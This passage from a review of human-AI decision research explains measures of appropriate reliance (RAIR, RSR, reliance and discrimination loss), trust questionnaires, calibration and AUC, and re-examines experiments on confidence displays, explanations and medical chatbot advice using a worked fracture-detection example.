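Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026), in *Calibrating Reliance*, reach that conclusion from six of the same seven data sets, which cover more than 300 clinicians. They found that clinicians failed to adopt right advice more often than they gave in to wrong advice, and they argue that the usual worry about over-reliance has drawn attention away from this problem. They also propose a single score for appropriate reliance, which came to 0.28 across the studies, a level they class as poor. However, the score can be low even when clinicians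 respond well to advice, because it divides by all cases and counts a case that the clinician and the AI both got right only if the clinician's confidence rose. In the X-ray example, a doctor who settled all 30 disputes correctly but whose confidence did not change in the other 70 cases would score only 0.30.

The seven studies also show that a RAIR and RSR above 50% are neither necessary nor sufficient for complementary performance. Campagner and colleagues call reliance appropriate if both exceed 50%, meaning that people accept most right corrections and reject most wrong ones. The clinicians who graded colitis accepted only a third of the right corrections, but still did better than the AI or their own first answers. A doctor with a RAIR of 0.6 and an RSR of 0.7 would meet the definition but get 79 of the 100 X-rays right, one fewer than the program.

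RAIR and RSR also leave out some of the improvement in the colitis study. The clinicians' final answers included 70 more correct ones than their first answers, but only 33 of these came from the cases that RAIR and RSR cover, in which either the clinician or the AI was right at the start and the other was wrong. The other 37 came from cases in which both were wrong or both were right at the start. Some clinicians evidently reconsidered and found an answer that neither had given. Schemmer and colleagues regard such cases as collaboration rather than reliance, but a hospital would want to know about them.

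### The problem with hindsight

All of these measures score a decision by how it turned out. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls this "outcome-graded" reliance and illustrates the problem with an example. Two people submit identical loan applications, and the AI predicts that neither will default. One repays and the other defaults. By these measures, a lender who followed the advice both times relied appropriately in the first case and over-relied in the second, although the lender had no way to tell the two applicants apart.

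They prefer "strategy-graded" reliance, in which following the AI is appropriate whenever it can be expected to do better than the person. If an AI is right 99.999% of the time and a person 60%, an unsure person should follow it, and doing so was still appropriate even if the AI turns out to be wrong in that case. The expectation depends on what the person knows. A photographer who usually leaves the exposure to the camera may override it in snow, where automatic exposure often fails.

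Outcome-graded scores can also be too high. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right 10% of the time but whose explanations always reveal whether it is right. Both accept every right answer and reject every wrong one, so their reliance is perfect. But Avery can solve 80% of the remaining images and Blake 50%, so their overall accuracy is 82% and 55%. A measure of reliance is a poor guide to the quality of decisions when people have to solve most of the problems themselves.

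Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, add that hindsight scoring does not separate how often people follow advice from how well they choose when to follow it, and that this can lead to contradictory diagnoses. For example, the doctor who switches at random in half of the disputes gets 75 cases right, fewer than the program's 80, and would do better by following it more, which looks like under-reliance. But of the doctor's 25 errors, 15 match wrong advice and only 10 come from rejecting right advice, which looks like over-reliance. A hospital that acted on the second diagnosis would warn the doctor against trusting the program and might make the results worse.

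### Separating how often from how well

Guo and colleagues compare people's results with what an ideally rational decision-maker would have achieved with the same information, rather than judging reliance in hindsight. That information consists of the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer. The ideal decision-maker knows how likely each answer is to be right given that information, but not which one is right. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) takes the same approach, arguing that any definition of appropriate reliance must allow for the limits of what people know when they decide.

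The method has five steps:

1. Measure the **reliance level**, which is the switch rate under another name.
2. Find the **rational baseline**, the better of two simple policies: always following the person's own answer and always following the AI's.
3. Find the **rational benchmark**, the score of the rational decision-maker who chooses between the two answers case by case. The reliance level of this decision-maker is the appropriate one.
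4. Find the best score that the rational decision-maker could get at the person's actual reliance level, by following the AI in the cases where its expected advantage is greatest.
5. Split the person's shortfall from the benchmark into two losses.

If $R_0$ is the baseline, $R$ the benchmark, $R_m$ the best score at the person's reliance level and $B$ the person's actual score, then

$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R_m}{R - R_0} \qquad\qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R_m - B}{R - R_0}$$

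Reliance loss is the drop in score from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss is the drop from following it in the wrong cases. Dividing each loss by $R - R_0$ expresses it as a fraction of the largest possible gain from combining the two sets of answers. The scores can be accuracy or any other payoff, so a missed fracture can be penalized more than a false alarm.

For the doctor who switches at random in half of the disputes, the baseline is 80, the score from always following the program. Suppose the images and answers contain enough clues to identify the better answer in every dispute. The benchmark is then 90. A rational doctor limited to 15 switches would make only good ones and score 85. The actual doctor makes ten good switches and five bad ones and scores 75. Reliance loss is (90 − 85)/(90 − 80), or 0.5, and discrimination loss is (85 − 75)/(90 − 80), or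 1.0. Choosing the wrong cases lost the doctor twice as many points as switching too rarely. The losses add up to more than 1 because the doctor scored below the baseline.

Suppose the clues are worthless, so that every dispute looks the same. Even the rational doctor, like the earlier one, then cannot tell good advice from bad, and total compliance is the best policy, although its RSR is 0. The two fractions are undefined because the benchmark equals the baseline, but the loss can still be counted in cases. Any doctor who switches in half of these disputes can expect a score of 75, which is five below the benchmark, and the whole shortfall comes from following the program too rarely.

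Most real cases probably lie in between. Suppose 20 of the disputed X-rays are sharp and 10 are blurred, and the program is right about 16 of the sharp ones but only 4 of the blurred ones. A rational doctor with no other useful information would follow the program on the sharp images and ignore it on the blurred ones, and would score 82. In hindsight, this doctor would have over-relied in four cases and under-relied in four others, with a RAIR of 0.8 and an RSR of 0.6, even though nobody with the same information could have done better.

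| What the disputed cases reveal | Benchmark | Best score at 50% reliance | Lost to reliance | Lost to discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer is right | 90 | 85 | 5 | 10 |
| Only whether the image is blurred | 82 | 79 | 3 | 4 |
| Nothing | 80 | 75 | 5 | 0 |

The doctor behaves the same way and scores 75 in all three rows. The hospital should either encourage this doctor to use the program more or teach them to spot its errors, depending on how much can be seen in the images.

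That is also the hardest thing to estimate. If every case is a different text or image, each appears with only one outcome, so a benchmark calculated directly from the data in effect gives the rational decision-maker the right answers. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this overfitting and treat such a benchmark as an upper limit. For a lower limit, they group similar cases and let the rational decision-maker see only the group, much like the doctor who sees only whether an image is blurred. They use the upper limit in their main analyses, which therefore include some hindsight, but they report that the lower limit supports the same conclusions.

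### Three experiments re-examined

Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with various kinds of help from an AI. The original analysis measured trust by how often people accepted the AI's answers, and found that the kinds of help ranked in the same order by trust as by accuracy. The reanalysis showed that, with every kind of help, people would have done better by always following the AI. Even the rational decision-maker gained little from also seeing people's own answers. Hardly any complementary performance was possible, so researchers could learn almost nothing about it from this experiment.

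Measuring reliance loss and discrimination loss separately showed why one kind of help worked better than another. People who saw how accurate the AI was did better than people who saw a heatmap of the words that had influenced it. Reliance loss was similar in the two groups, but discrimination loss was smaller for those who saw the AI's accuracy. Comparing acceptance rates could not have separated the two losses.

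Bansal and colleagues chose an AI about as accurate as their participants, which avoided the problem of a dominant AI. On questions from a law-school admission test, people using the AI did better than either alone, but explanations of its answers did not improve results further. They suspected over-reliance, because explanations helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. The reanalysis found that people did follow the AI somewhat more often than was ideal, but that this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from choosing poorly when to follow it. Telling these people to trust the AI less would therefore have achieved almost nothing. Guo and colleagues suggest explanations that show where the AI is likely to fail.

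In the last experiment, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction immediately and others only after making their own. They found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. Guo and colleagues found that the baseline was slightly higher for the group that saw the prediction immediately, so equal accuracy meant that this group did worse relative to its baseline. Those who answered first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have brought their overall reliance on the AI closer to the right level without helping them choose when to rely on it.

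Guo and colleagues acknowledge that an intervention meant to reduce one kind of loss will probably affect the other. Their framework also doesn't distinguish between two possible causes of discrimination loss, since a person may misjudge either the AI's chances of being right or their own. It doesn't yet handle numerical estimates, where people can settle on a figure between their own and the AI's.

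### First answers and small samples

RAIR, RSR and the framework of Guo and colleagues all require the person's own first answer. Most tools in daily use don't record that answer, and asking for it can change the reliance that researchers want to measure, as the experiments with veterinary radiologists and puzzle-solvers suggested.

The measures also leave out most of the data. In the X-ray example, RAIR uses only 20 of the 100 cases and RSR only 10. Schemmer and colleagues gave each participant 16 hotel reviews, chosen so that the AI was wrong on half of them, although it was right 86% of the time overall. Since people were right a little more than half the time, each measure had only about four cases per person, and a single change of mind could move that person's RAIR by 25 points. If the reviews had reflected the AI's overall accuracy, there would have been even fewer cases for RSR.

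Averages over many people are steadier, but not always by much. The high RAIR in the spinal X-ray study is based on 47 disputes. If those disputes were independent, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 90%. The uncertainty is larger than that because the disputes came from only seven orthopaedic surgeons.

Better AI makes the problem worse. When the program is right in 95 of 100 cases, like the stronger version described earlier, the doctor alone is right in only two. A hospital would need 2,500 X-rays to collect 50 such cases. It would therefore have the least evidence of its doctors' ability to catch the program's errors when the program is so accurate that they are tempted to stop checking.

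### When the recorded outcome is the wrong one

Every measure in this section also treats the recorded outcome as the truth. Guerdan, Holstein and Wu (2022) argue in *Under-reliance or misalignment?* that this is often a mistake outside the laboratory, because AI systems predict outcomes that are easy to record, while people care about something broader. They call this gap "outcome measurement error".

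Young defendants are more likely to be re-arrested, so risk-assessment tools tend to rate them as high-risk. Judges sometimes release them anyway because they consider the young less culpable. If a released defendant is later re-arrested, the usual scoring counts the release as under-reliance on a correct prediction, although the judge may have been weighing culpability rather than predicting re-arrest. Similarly, in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a tool for assessing reports of possible child abuse predicts whether the child will be in foster care within two years, but social workers want to know whether the child is in danger now.

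Past decisions distort the record as well. If a social worker investigates a high-risk family and the help that follows prevents abuse, the data record no abuse. A model trained on such data will underestimate the risk to the families who benefit most from an investigation, and a social worker who rightly overrides it will appear under-reliant. In other cases the outcome is missing, because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have been re-arrested if released, or whether a rejected borrower would have repaid a loan. Guerdan and colleagues cite research in which human decisions looked better once the analysis accounted for these missing outcomes.

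A modest number of wrong labels can change how a person is rated. Suppose the hospital's records are wrong about 6 of the 20 disputed X-rays on which they list the program as correct. A doctor who switches to the program's answer on the other 14 and keeps the original answer on those 6 has handled all 20 correctly, but has a recorded RAIR of 0.7. A better statistical method does not fix this. Under the framework of Guo and colleagues, the six would also count as losses, and their reanalysis of the re-arrest experiment likewise treats re-arrest as the truth.

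Guerdan and colleagues worry most about how organisations will use such numbers. A manager who sees "under-reliance" may press staff to follow the tool when the staff object to the outcome it was built to predict, not to its accuracy. They recommend finding out which of these objections led to an override before trying to reduce overrides.

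## Reported trust and calibration

Measuring reported trust takes much less work than calculating RAIR or RSR. People use a system, or watch it work, and then rate statements about it on a questionnaire. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI measure it this way.

### What a trust questionnaire measures

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) describes a trust questionnaire with only two rated questions, which ask whether people trust the system and whether they are prepared to rely on it. AI researchers most often use the Trust between People and Automation scale, which has 12 statements that people rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven of the statements express trust, such as "I am confident in the AI", and five express distrust. Many researchers reverse the distrust ratings, so that a 7 becomes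 a 1, and then average all 12 into a single score.

Scharowski and colleagues tested whether the scale works for AI and found that reported trust fell when errors were obvious. They showed 1,485 people two videos each, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car, and the AI failed in one of the two. The failing chatbot said that 50 is bigger than 5,000 and that the sky is brown. The failing car did not seem to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing. Average trust was 4.6 for the chatbot that answered correctly and 2.0 for the one that failed. For the cars, it was 4.1 without the failure and 2.1 with it.

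The single score was less successful, because trust and distrust ratings were not close enough to opposites to justify combining them (their correlation was −0.70, where −1 would mean exact opposites). Someone who has never used a chatbot and has no opinion of it might answer 4 to everything and score 4. Someone with a well-informed opinion, who trusts it to write poems but not to find scientific papers, might average 5 on the trust statements and 5.4 on the distrust statements, and would also score 4. Scharowski and colleagues recommend reporting trust and distrust separately, although they acknowledge that people may respond differently to negative statements just because of the wording.

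A questionnaire can show whether people feel comfortable with a system, find it tiring, have complaints about it or would want to use it again, because they know these things better than anyone else. They know less about how often the system is right, since they can judge that only if they recognise its errors, and a doctor who could spot every error made by a program that detects fractures would hardly need the program.

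### Whether the system deserves the score

Trust is useful to the extent that it matches what the system can do. People who trust a system too much follow its bad advice, and people who trust it too little ignore its good advice. Suppose an update to the hospital's fracture program lowers its accuracy from 80% to 60%. The doctor, who is right in 70% of cases, should now trust it less. If the average trust score among the hospital's doctors stays at 5 out of 7, a manager who looks only at the questionnaire will see no problem.

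Reported trust does not always follow a system's reliability. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) asked people to identify colours with the help of an automated aid. The aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% during the task for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Reported trust did not differ between the groups at any point, but how much people depended on the aid did follow its reliability. In this experiment, people's behaviour was a better guide to the aid's quality than their reported trust.

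Higher trust can also go with accepting more advice, both right and wrong. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) had 223 dermatologists rate 24 skin lesions from benign to malignant, see an AI's rating and then revise their own. The researchers made the AI wrong on five lesions and told the dermatologists it was 80% accurate. Afterwards, the dermatologists rated five statements about trust, such as "I believe in the system." Those who reported more trust accepted more of the AI's right corrections (a higher RAIR), but also gave up more of their own right answers (a lower RSR).

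The relationship was weak, with trust accounting for about 6% of the variation in RAIR and 4% in RSR. The paper reports 24% and 21%, but its test statistics imply the smaller figures. As a group, the dermatologists had a RAIR of 10% and an RSR of 86%, roughly what they would have scored by switching answers at random in a tenth of their disagreements with the AI. The AI raised their accuracy by only about one percentage point.

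More trust in the AI would probably have helped the dermatologists in this experiment. In 1,953 cases, only one of them, the dermatologist or the AI, was right at first, and in 1,384 of those it was the AI (ratings near the middle of the scale counted as wrong). Accepting more of the AI's advice, both right and wrong, would therefore have given the dermatologists more right answers overall, but the same trust in a much less accurate AI would have done harm.

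### Calibration and discrimination

A trust score of 5 out of 7 doesn't correspond to any particular accuracy, so researchers ask people how likely an AI's answer is to be right, which can be compared with accuracy directly. A person's confidence is calibrated if about 70% of the answers they rate 70% likely to be right are right, about 90% of those they rate 90% likely, and so on.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

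$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{confidence}_m - \text{accuracy}_m\,\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$ and $N$ is the total number of answers. Suppose the doctor states a confidence in each of the program's 100 answers, of which 80 are right:

| Doctor's confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 54 | 90% | 5 points |
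| 70% | 20 | 16 | 80% | 10 points |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0 points |

The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.05. On average, the doctor's confidence differs from the program's accuracy by five percentage points.

A doctor who knows only that the program is 80% accurate can do better on this measure by giving every answer 80% confidence. All the answers then fall into one group with 80% accuracy, so the calibration error is zero even though the doctor doesn't know which 20 answers are wrong.

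Finding the wrong answers takes discrimination, which researchers often measure with the AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the probability that the doctor reported more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer from the program than in a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. It is 0.5 for someone who is guessing and 1 for someone who always reports more confidence in right answers than in wrong ones.

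| Doctor's confidence in the program's answers | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 80% for every answer | 0 | 0.50 |
| 95% for every answer | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 95%, 70% or 50%, as in the first table | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| 70% for every right answer, 60% for every wrong one | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| 86% if the doctor agrees with the program, 67% if not | 0 | 0.63 |

The doctor who says 70% for right answers and 60% for wrong ones has the worst calibration error in the table but is the only one who could catch every mistake. Someone who noticed the pattern could read 70% as "right" and 60% as "wrong". This correction wouldn't work for the doctor who says 80% every time, because the number is the same for right and wrong answers.

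The last row of the table shows another weakness of averages. The program is right in 86% of the cases where the doctor initially agrees with it, but in only 67% of the cases where they disagree. So the doctor who gives every answer 80% confidence is overconfident in the program when they disagree, which is when its advice could change the decision. A doctor who adjusts their confidence according to whether the program agrees gets an AUC of 0.63, but still cannot tell the good corrections from the bad ones. Raees and Papangelis note that people may also put high trust in a system because it agrees with them, without assessing its advice.

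Researchers can apply the same idea to behaviour. Ibrahim and colleagues propose using studies with planted errors to plot how often people rely on a language model's answers against how often those answers are right.

### What language models know and what users think they know

A chatbot's model assigns probabilities to possible answers, which give some indication of whether its answer is right, but readers usually see only the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared the model's internal confidence, as reflected in these probabilities, with the confidence of people who read its explanation.

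In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 answers and estimated the probability that each was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and a version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions. The researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

The models' internal confidence had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, while people's confidence had an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60, only a little better than guessing and slightly below what the doctor gets by noticing agreement. People also had a higher calibration error than all three models. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated the models' accuracy.

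The second experiment, with 179 different participants, varied the wording and length of the explanations. They began with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Some were long (a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5), some were short (34 words), and some gave only the answer and the statement of confidence, in about nine words. Participants' confidence closely followed the wording. It also rose with length, but the extra text did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference that is probably due to chance.

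Steyvers and colleagues then worked out what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. They used only the ratings from the second experiment in which uncertain wording had accompanied low model confidence, or confident wording had accompanied high confidence. Both calibration and discrimination improved, which suggests that people can use accurate expressions of uncertainty.

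On the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose a final answer, and these answers did not become more accurate. Most participants knew too little about the subjects to correct an answer they doubted. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when they rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Better calibration improves decisions only if people who distrust an answer can find a better one, such as by looking it up or asking an expert.

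The three models are now well out of date, but newer work also finds that models' confidence signals only partly separate right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published results and finds that AUCs for these signals on realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. In its example, a model that cut its error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers would have to withhold more than half of its right ones. Users who knew exactly how confident the model was would still accept some errors and reject many right answers.

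### When people trust the worse design

Trust scores are a good substitute for measuring decisions only if people give higher scores to designs that help them decide well. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* by asking people to judge from photographs whether the fat content of meals was above a given percentage. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time advised them. For half of the meals, it explained its answer by showing four similar meals, and for the other half, it listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

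The 65 people who saw both kinds of explanation trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients than when it showed similar meals (3.68 compared with 3.44 on a five-point scale), and 63% preferred the lists. When the AI was right, they did about equally well with either. When it was wrong, they gave the correct answer 48% of the time with lists of ingredients and 63% with similar meals. A designer who chose based on trust or preference would have picked the version that left people worse at catching errors.

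A common shortcut in this field is a "proxy task", in which people predict what the AI will decide instead of making the decision themselves. Among 183 people who did this, the preference reversed. They trusted the AI more when it showed similar meals (3.55 against 3.40), and their accuracy was the same with both kinds of explanation. The proxy task requires people to study the explanation, whereas people making a decision can skip it and accept the recommendation. Thinking aloud may also have changed people's preferences. In a small follow-up, eight of 11 people who thought aloud while making real decisions preferred the similar meals.

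Trust and performance sometimes rose together. People who saw any explanation trusted the AI more than people who saw only its recommendation, and they also made more accurate decisions (74% right, compared with 68%). Higher trust can therefore accompany better performance in one comparison and worse performance in another, even within the same experiment.

In a later experiment, reported in *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested "cognitive forcing" designs, which push people to think before accepting advice. They asked 199 people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a meal and replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrates. Some designs showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. With cognitive forcing, people first had to ask for the suggestion, make their own decision or wait 30 seconds, depending on the design.

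When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people using the ordinary designs followed it 64% of the time and found the right ingredient 8% of the time. With cognitive forcing, those figures were 48% and 27%. Without any AI, people found the right ingredient in 49% of the same meals, so they did much worse with a wrong recommendation, even with cognitive forcing. Across all the meals, including those where the AI was right, people did about equally well with the two kinds of design (56% and 57%).

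The paper's abstract reports that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, but the evidence for this is mixed. Trust averaged 3.91 with the ordinary designs and 3.72 with cognitive forcing, and willingness to use the system frequently averaged 3.78 and 3.62. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. However, people found the cognitive forcing designs clearly more complex.

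The stronger evidence comes from comparing individual ratings. People who reported more trust, or liked the system more, did worse when the AI was wrong, and those who found the task harder were better at spotting the ingredient it had missed. Trust may have led people to accept wrong suggestions, or people who accepted them may not have noticed the errors and so had no reason to lower their trust. Either way, high ratings may come from the users who need the most help.

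### Trust in inaccurate medical answers

People who ask a chatbot about their health often can't check the answer. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on an online health platform and had a language model answer them too. Four physicians rated the model's answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high-accuracy and 44% as low-accuracy. The low-accuracy group included answers the physicians doubted and answers they considered wrong.

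Across three experiments, 300 members of the public then read a mixture of doctors' answers, high-accuracy AI answers and low-accuracy AI answers. People who did not know the source rated the low-accuracy answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers, and were about as inclined to follow them. They rated only the high-accuracy answers clearly above the doctors', so their ratings may have tracked accuracy to some extent, but they still rated the low-accuracy answers highly for advice that physicians doubted.

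In one experiment, people also guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer and rated their confidence. They guessed correctly 50% to 53% of the time, which is about chance. Their average confidence was close to 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong, so they showed neither calibration nor discrimination on this question.

In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) found people more perceptive. They showed 115 people 15 short conversations in which a chatbot gave advice on chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn or a child's fever. Trust was about two points lower on a seven-point scale when the advice was inaccurate, a large difference. Even so, between 11% and 36% of people, depending on the conversation, agreed that inaccurate advice was accurate. The most convincing inaccurate advice was about the headache, where bad advice could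 be dangerous.

Several differences between the studies could explain the contrast. Denecke and Gabarron chose common complaints that they expected people to understand, and showed everyone three conversations about each, so participants could compare good and bad advice on the same symptom. Shekar's participants saw ten questions picked at random from a wide range, including some on surgery and drug interactions. Denecke and Gabarron also relied on their own judgment of which advice was accurate, without a check by clinicians. Together with the videos of the brown sky, the results suggest that reported trust falls much more when people can recognise an error themselves than when they would need medical knowledge to do so.

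Researchers are also developing questionnaires specifically to measure trust in AI-generated health advice, such as the one in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*. These can measure trust more precisely, but they can't show whether the advice deserved it.

### Population surveys

Large surveys usually ask about AI in general, without having people use a particular system. One of them, *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, collected about 13,500 answers to each question. It found that 43.9% of patients trusted AI to provide reliable health information, and 43.6% trusted it to give accurate information about their diagnosis. It also found that 48.5% were confident that AI would improve health care, compared with 77.3% of the 211 patients who described themselves as AI experts.

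Anyone planning to introduce AI in a hospital can use such numbers to estimate how many patients may object and which groups are more sceptical. Women, for instance, were less confident than men that AI would improve health care (45.0% compared with 51.4%). But the numbers cannot be used to judge whether 44% is too much trust or too little. That depends on which system a patient has in mind and how accurate it is, and a general question about "AI" specifies neither. One patient may be thinking of a chatbot and another of a program that reads scans.

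How much people trust AI is also a poor measure of how much they use it. In Denecke and Gabarron's study, the 45% of participants who had already asked a chatbot for medical advice trusted the chatbot's advice slightly less than those who never had, although that difference may be due to chance. Some people may use a chatbot they don't fully trust and check its answers, while others may trust AI but have no occasion to use it. Researchers have to ask the same people about both trust and use to find out whether the two go together, and they have to look at the decisions that follow to find out whether using AI does people any good.

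### Trust as a predictor of use

The best argument for measuring trust is that it may predict whether people will use a system. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, a review, describes trust as crucial for the adoption of automation and warns that a lack of it can reduce reliance. If doctors distrust an accurate program their hospital has bought, a questionnaire could reveal the problem before there are enough cases to calculate a RAIR.

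There is some evidence for this. *Psychological determinants of trust and reliance on automated decision-support systems* reports that people's assessments of a system shape their trust in it, which in turn shapes their intention to rely on it. But people may not act on their intentions, and trust and intention were both self-reported, so someone who likes a system may rate everything about it highly. Studies that also observe behaviour disagree with each other. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites some that found a strong relationship between reported trust and reliance, and others that found large differences between them, which one group of researchers called the "trust reliance paradox".

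The study of dermatologists provides better evidence because Küper and colleagues measured both trust and decisions. Dermatologists with less trust accepted fewer of the AI's valid corrections, so low trust was a weak sign of disuse. But trust explained so little of the difference between doctors that it would have been a poor way to identify those who were benefiting too little from its advice. The average dermatologist ignored nine out of ten valid corrections, so even many of the more trusting ones must have made little use of the AI.

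Low trust scores are probably most useful as a reason to ask why doctors distrust a program. If they underestimate its accuracy, the hospital could show them its record. If the program is slow and awkward, the hospital could improve the software. Doctors may also distrust a program because they have seen it make mistakes. If those mistakes are real and frequent, the distrust is correct, and a campaign to raise trust would make the doctors' decisions worse.

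## Experiments with fixed recommendations and explanations

A hospital that wants doctors to make better use of its fracture program could have the program show its overall accuracy, its confidence in each answer or the reasons for its answers. Researchers have tested all three in controlled experiments in which the AI gives a label, a score or a short explanation and cannot discuss it. Several of these additions changed how often people followed the AI, but few made people's decisions clearly more accurate.

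### Telling people how accurate the AI is

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) ran large randomised experiments to test whether laypeople's trust in a model depends on its stated accuracy, the accuracy they observe in use, or both. They measured trust by how often people changed their predictions to match the model's and by how much people said they trusted it. Both kinds of accuracy affected trust, and the effect of stated accuracy could change with the accuracy people then observed.

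A stated accuracy can help a doctor who doesn't know whether the program is better than they are, but it doesn't show which answers are wrong. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) found that familiar analogies made an AI's accuracy easier to understand but didn't necessarily improve people's reliance on it or their results.

People also need to know how accurate they are themselves. In the logic experiment by He and colleagues, people who overestimated their own performance followed the AI less than others did. Some participants took a tutorial that gave them the correct answers and explained their mistakes. The tutorial made their self-assessments more accurate, but the overestimators' reliance and performance improved too little to rule out chance. People who had underestimated themselves did significantly worse after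 the tutorial. The researchers suspect that learning how good they were made these people feel superior to the AI.

### Showing the AI's confidence

A confidence score estimates how likely each answer is to be right, so it could in principle help people decide which advice to follow. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested this with 72 online workers. Participants read eight facts about a person from a 1994 census, such as age, occupation and education, and predicted whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. They then chose between their own prediction and the AI's. Half of them saw how often the AI was right on similar people, for instance "9 times out of 10".

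Showing people the AI's confidence was a success by the standards of trust calibration. People who saw it switched to the AI's answer more often, mainly when confidence was above 80%, while those who didn't see it switched about equally often at every level. Showing the score worked just as well when participants had to choose whether to let the AI decide before seeing its prediction.

However, people's final decisions were about equally accurate with and without the score. On their own, people were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%. When the AI was confident, people had usually given the same answer already, so there were few disagreements to resolve. When it was unsure, people tended to find the case hard too. They were less accurate than the AI at every level of its confidence, so even when it was unsure, preferring their own answers would not have improved their accuracy on average.

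Zhang and colleagues also tried to give people an advantage by withholding marital status, the most informative of the eight facts, from one version of the AI and telling participants it was missing. These participants did not follow the AI any less, and they didn't do any better than the AI. This may be because withholding the fact lowered the AI's accuracy on ordinary cases only from 84% to 83%.

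The main comparison had only 36 people on each side, so the experiment could have missed a small gain in accuracy. Participants also saw equal numbers of cases from five bands of AI confidence between 50% and 100%. This gave them many more uncertain cases than they would normally see and lowered the AI's accuracy to 75%.

### Explanations when the AI is the better partner

An explanation might expose the flaw in a wrong answer, which a confidence score can't do. Zhang and colleagues also tested this, using a chart that showed how much each fact had contributed to the AI's prediction. At every level of AI confidence, people who saw the chart switched about as often as people who saw only the prediction, and they were no more accurate. But only nine people saw the chart, so the result is weak evidence about explanations in general.

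Other early experiments had reported that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, looked at eight such results and found that in every one, the AI alone did better than people using it. Four of them show the pattern:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51% right | 87% right | 75% right |
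| Predicting income | 65% right | 75% right | 73% right |
| Judging the fat content of meals | 46% right | 75% right | 74% right |
| Estimating house prices (average error) | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |

When an AI is much more accurate than the people using it, an explanation can raise accuracy just by persuading them to follow the AI more often. Zhang and colleagues noticed this in the first hotel-review experiment, where explanations and other additions to the display had made people accept more of the AI's answers, both right and wrong.

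### Explanations when person and AI are equally good

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks and examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Some online workers judged whether 50 beer or book reviews were positive or negative, and others answered 20 questions from a law-school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the questions. Each condition had about 100 people. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. The explanation highlighted words or phrases that supported an answer in the reviews, and gave a short written argument for the law-school questions.

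On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. When they saw the AI's answer and confidence, they were right 89% of the time, better than people or the AI alone. People with this help also did better than people or the AI alone on the other two tasks, although on book reviews the gain over people alone was only about 2%. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy further on any task. On beer reviews, for example, people who also saw the AI's reasons for its answer were right 88% of the time.

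Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether or not it was right. On beer reviews and law-school questions, people who saw an explanation for the AI's answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. A team that measured only agreement would have counted both effects as improvements.

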